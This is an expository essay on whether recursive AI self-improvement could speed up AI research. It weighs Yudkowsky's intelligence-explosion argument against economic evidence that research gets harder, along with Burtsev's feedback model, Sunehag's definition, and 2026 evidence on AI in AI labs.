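Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. At k = 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the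 example shows why the delay in a feedback loop matters as much as its strength.

He then described three possible futures for AI. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. If w units of work yield an improvement of log₁₀ w, then 1,000 units yield 3, and adding those 3 to the work raises the yield only to 3.001. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up an economy in which no single system matters much. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new factories.

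His argument for the explosion has two parts. First, the evolution of the human brain didn't take exponentially more time for each major gain in ability, so intelligence may not be as hard to improve as a fizzle would require. Second, people have never been able to use scientific advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. The evolutionary evidence is weak because it concerns a very different process with few comparable steps, but the point about self-modification is much stronger.

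### Why research gets harder

Economists have measured the other side of this balance. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues also report that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. New fields have not made up for exhausted ones. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while its productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

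By their figures, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. If each doubling had itself added more than 14% to the effective number of researchers, chip progress would have sped up without anyone hiring more people.

The chip data already include some feedback, because engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. These better tools did not stop the engineers' productivity from falling. But a better chip did not create more engineers or change how they learn, as the reinvestment Yudkowsky had in mind would. Bloom and colleagues make no assumption about meta-learning. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of college graduates, and measure what that effort produces. Their results are strong evidence that research gets harder, but they can't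 show whether AI researchers that improve themselves would improve fast enough to make up for it.

### Difficulty and delay together

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts feedback, difficulty and delay into one equation. Capability, x, measures how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. The rate of progress is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ,

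where r is the research effort that would happen anyway and f(x) shrinks as research gets harder. The feedback Φ depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes a while to reach the next system. Whether small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how fast research gets harder. If R is above 1, an extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. In the chip example, feedback that added 20% to effective research with each doubling would give an R of about 1.4, while feedback that added 10% would give about 0.7.

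Research effort r doesn't appear in R. A laboratory that doubles its spending may progress much faster while its feedback remains weak, so rapid progress is not evidence that R exceeds 1. The delay doesn't appear in R either, but it limits the speed of any takeoff. An extra improvement can multiply by at most R in each delay period, however much research the laboratory does. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the improvement can double at most once every six months.

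Burtsev then ran the model with a fixed limit on what the current approach to AI can achieve. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way, and used a delay of six months. The peak values of R in this table follow from his formulas.

| Strength of feedback, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
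| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Whether R crosses 1 matters less than one might think, because feedback too weak to cause an explosion can still speed up progress a great deal. When a is 3, R barely exceeds 1, and only for about a fifth of the way to the limit, yet the second interval shrinks from 72 years to 12. When a is 0.5, R stays well below 1, but the feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

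Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different outcomes and took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, so the years are not forecasts. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ for AI research. The fixed limit guarantees that R eventually falls towards zero, so we can't use the model to determine whether self-improvement would end. Burtsev notes that a new kind of architecture or training method could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

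He also shows that looking at only one laboratory may be misleading. Suppose an extra improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of an improvement there in the next cycle and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.7. But if both start with one extra improvement, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle, so improvements grow across the pair.

### Effort and calendar time

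In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a system helping to build its own successor, which then needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger one with the same work. This pattern must hold over several generations. The test is stricter than a swap test in one respect, because the successor has to improve on itself and any rise in difficulty counts against it. The improvers in the earlier example, which were 20% better each time but faced problems 30% harder, would pass a swap test and fail Sunehag's. If resources stay constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's condition that R exceeds 1 is roughly equivalent to Sunehag's test.

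Progress can speed up in calendar time even when a system fails this test. Suppose an advance takes 1,000 hours of human work and 2,000 hours of machine work, and a laboratory can supply 100 human hours and 1,000 machine hours a day. The people need ten days and the machines two, so the advance takes at least ten days even if they work in parallel. The next advance takes only 300 human hours, because agents write more of the code, but 6,000 machine hours. Total work has more than doubled, but the advance can take six days. Cutting human work further won't shorten that, because the machine work now takes longer than the human work.

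A large search can also succeed without making the next success easier. Sunehag's example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. Whether the proof makes mathematicians or machines better at the next problem depends on whether it contains reusable methods. There are early signs that it does, since a paper posted the next day used a language model to build on the proof and obtain a further result.

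### AI in AI research in 2026

A language model that learns within a run loses the improvement when its memory is cleared, unless someone saves what it found. A laboratory that uses the model to write training code, prepare tasks and analyse experiments may produce a better successor months later, even if the model itself learned nothing. Burtsev and Sunehag both count a laboratory's people, computers and procedures as part of the system that improves itself. By that definition, recursive self-improvement already exists, though how strong it is remains an open question.

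AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Sunehag cites a figure from GitHub, the largest host of software projects, which recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code will help train later models. In February Scale AI, which supplies training data, reported that reinforcement learning environments were part of almost half of its new model-training projects.

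These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI did all of it instantly, the project would still take 60% as long, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Estimating the effect on the pace of AI development would require knowing how much longer comparable advances would have taken without AI, which can't be determined from counts of code.

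Tests on research tasks come closer. Burtsev mentions several, including PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research. Such tests measure parts of the feedback loop, but he points out that they don't yet show how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development.

A system could write excellent training code but be bad at choosing which changes to keep. Its ideas would then often fail in testing or never reach the next system, so χ in Burtsev's model would be low even if the system worked almost entirely by itself.

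Research on self-improving systems suggests that poor judgement is a weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that language models revising their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse when nothing outside the model checks the result. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, warn that errors in feedback can accumulate over successive rounds. Robots face a further difficulty because every trial takes time and wears down hardware. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that none of the robot studies it reviews has yet isolated a gain due to recursion.

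### How much AI research might speed up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. On this view, a jump in what AI can do in the laboratory doesn't bring an equal jump in its effects. They also argue for making society more resilient to whatever harms AI causes.

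The need for human work could hold back progress inside laboratories too. DiscoRL and AIDE² both found real improvements, but people supplied the tasks and the scores. If choosing what to measure is the hard part of research, automating the rest will save effort, but that choice will still limit progress.

The best argument for rapid acceleration starts from the fact that much of AI research is easy to score. An agent can measure whether a new training method reaches a given accuracy with less computing power, so it can test thousands of ideas without waiting for a person to judge them. Bloom's figures come from a time when every additional researcher took decades to raise and educate, whereas a laboratory can run another copy of its best model as soon as it has the chips, and can upgrade every copy at once. Software changes can also take effect in days. On Burtsev's figures, the consequences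 can be large even if R doesn't exceed 1.

Falling research productivity in other fields doesn't refute this case. Its weakest assumption is that adding copies of a model speeds up research as much as adding researchers would. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. Even if sixteen agents shared the work evenly, they would finish in a quarter of the time rather than a sixteenth. They would also compete with experiments for chips. Still, a fourfold speed-up would be enormous, and a laboratory with enough chips might gladly pay for it.

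The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss AI's effects on society, and progress inside laboratories could accelerate for years before hospitals or courts changed much. Their argument counts against rapid acceleration in AI research only if laboratories also change slowly, which depends on how much of their work can be scored reliably. If most of the remaining work is choosing problems and recognising which results matter, faster coding and experiments will soon stop shortening the development cycle. But if it is mostly running experiments that a computer can grade, better models could keep shortening the cycle until laboratories run short of chips.
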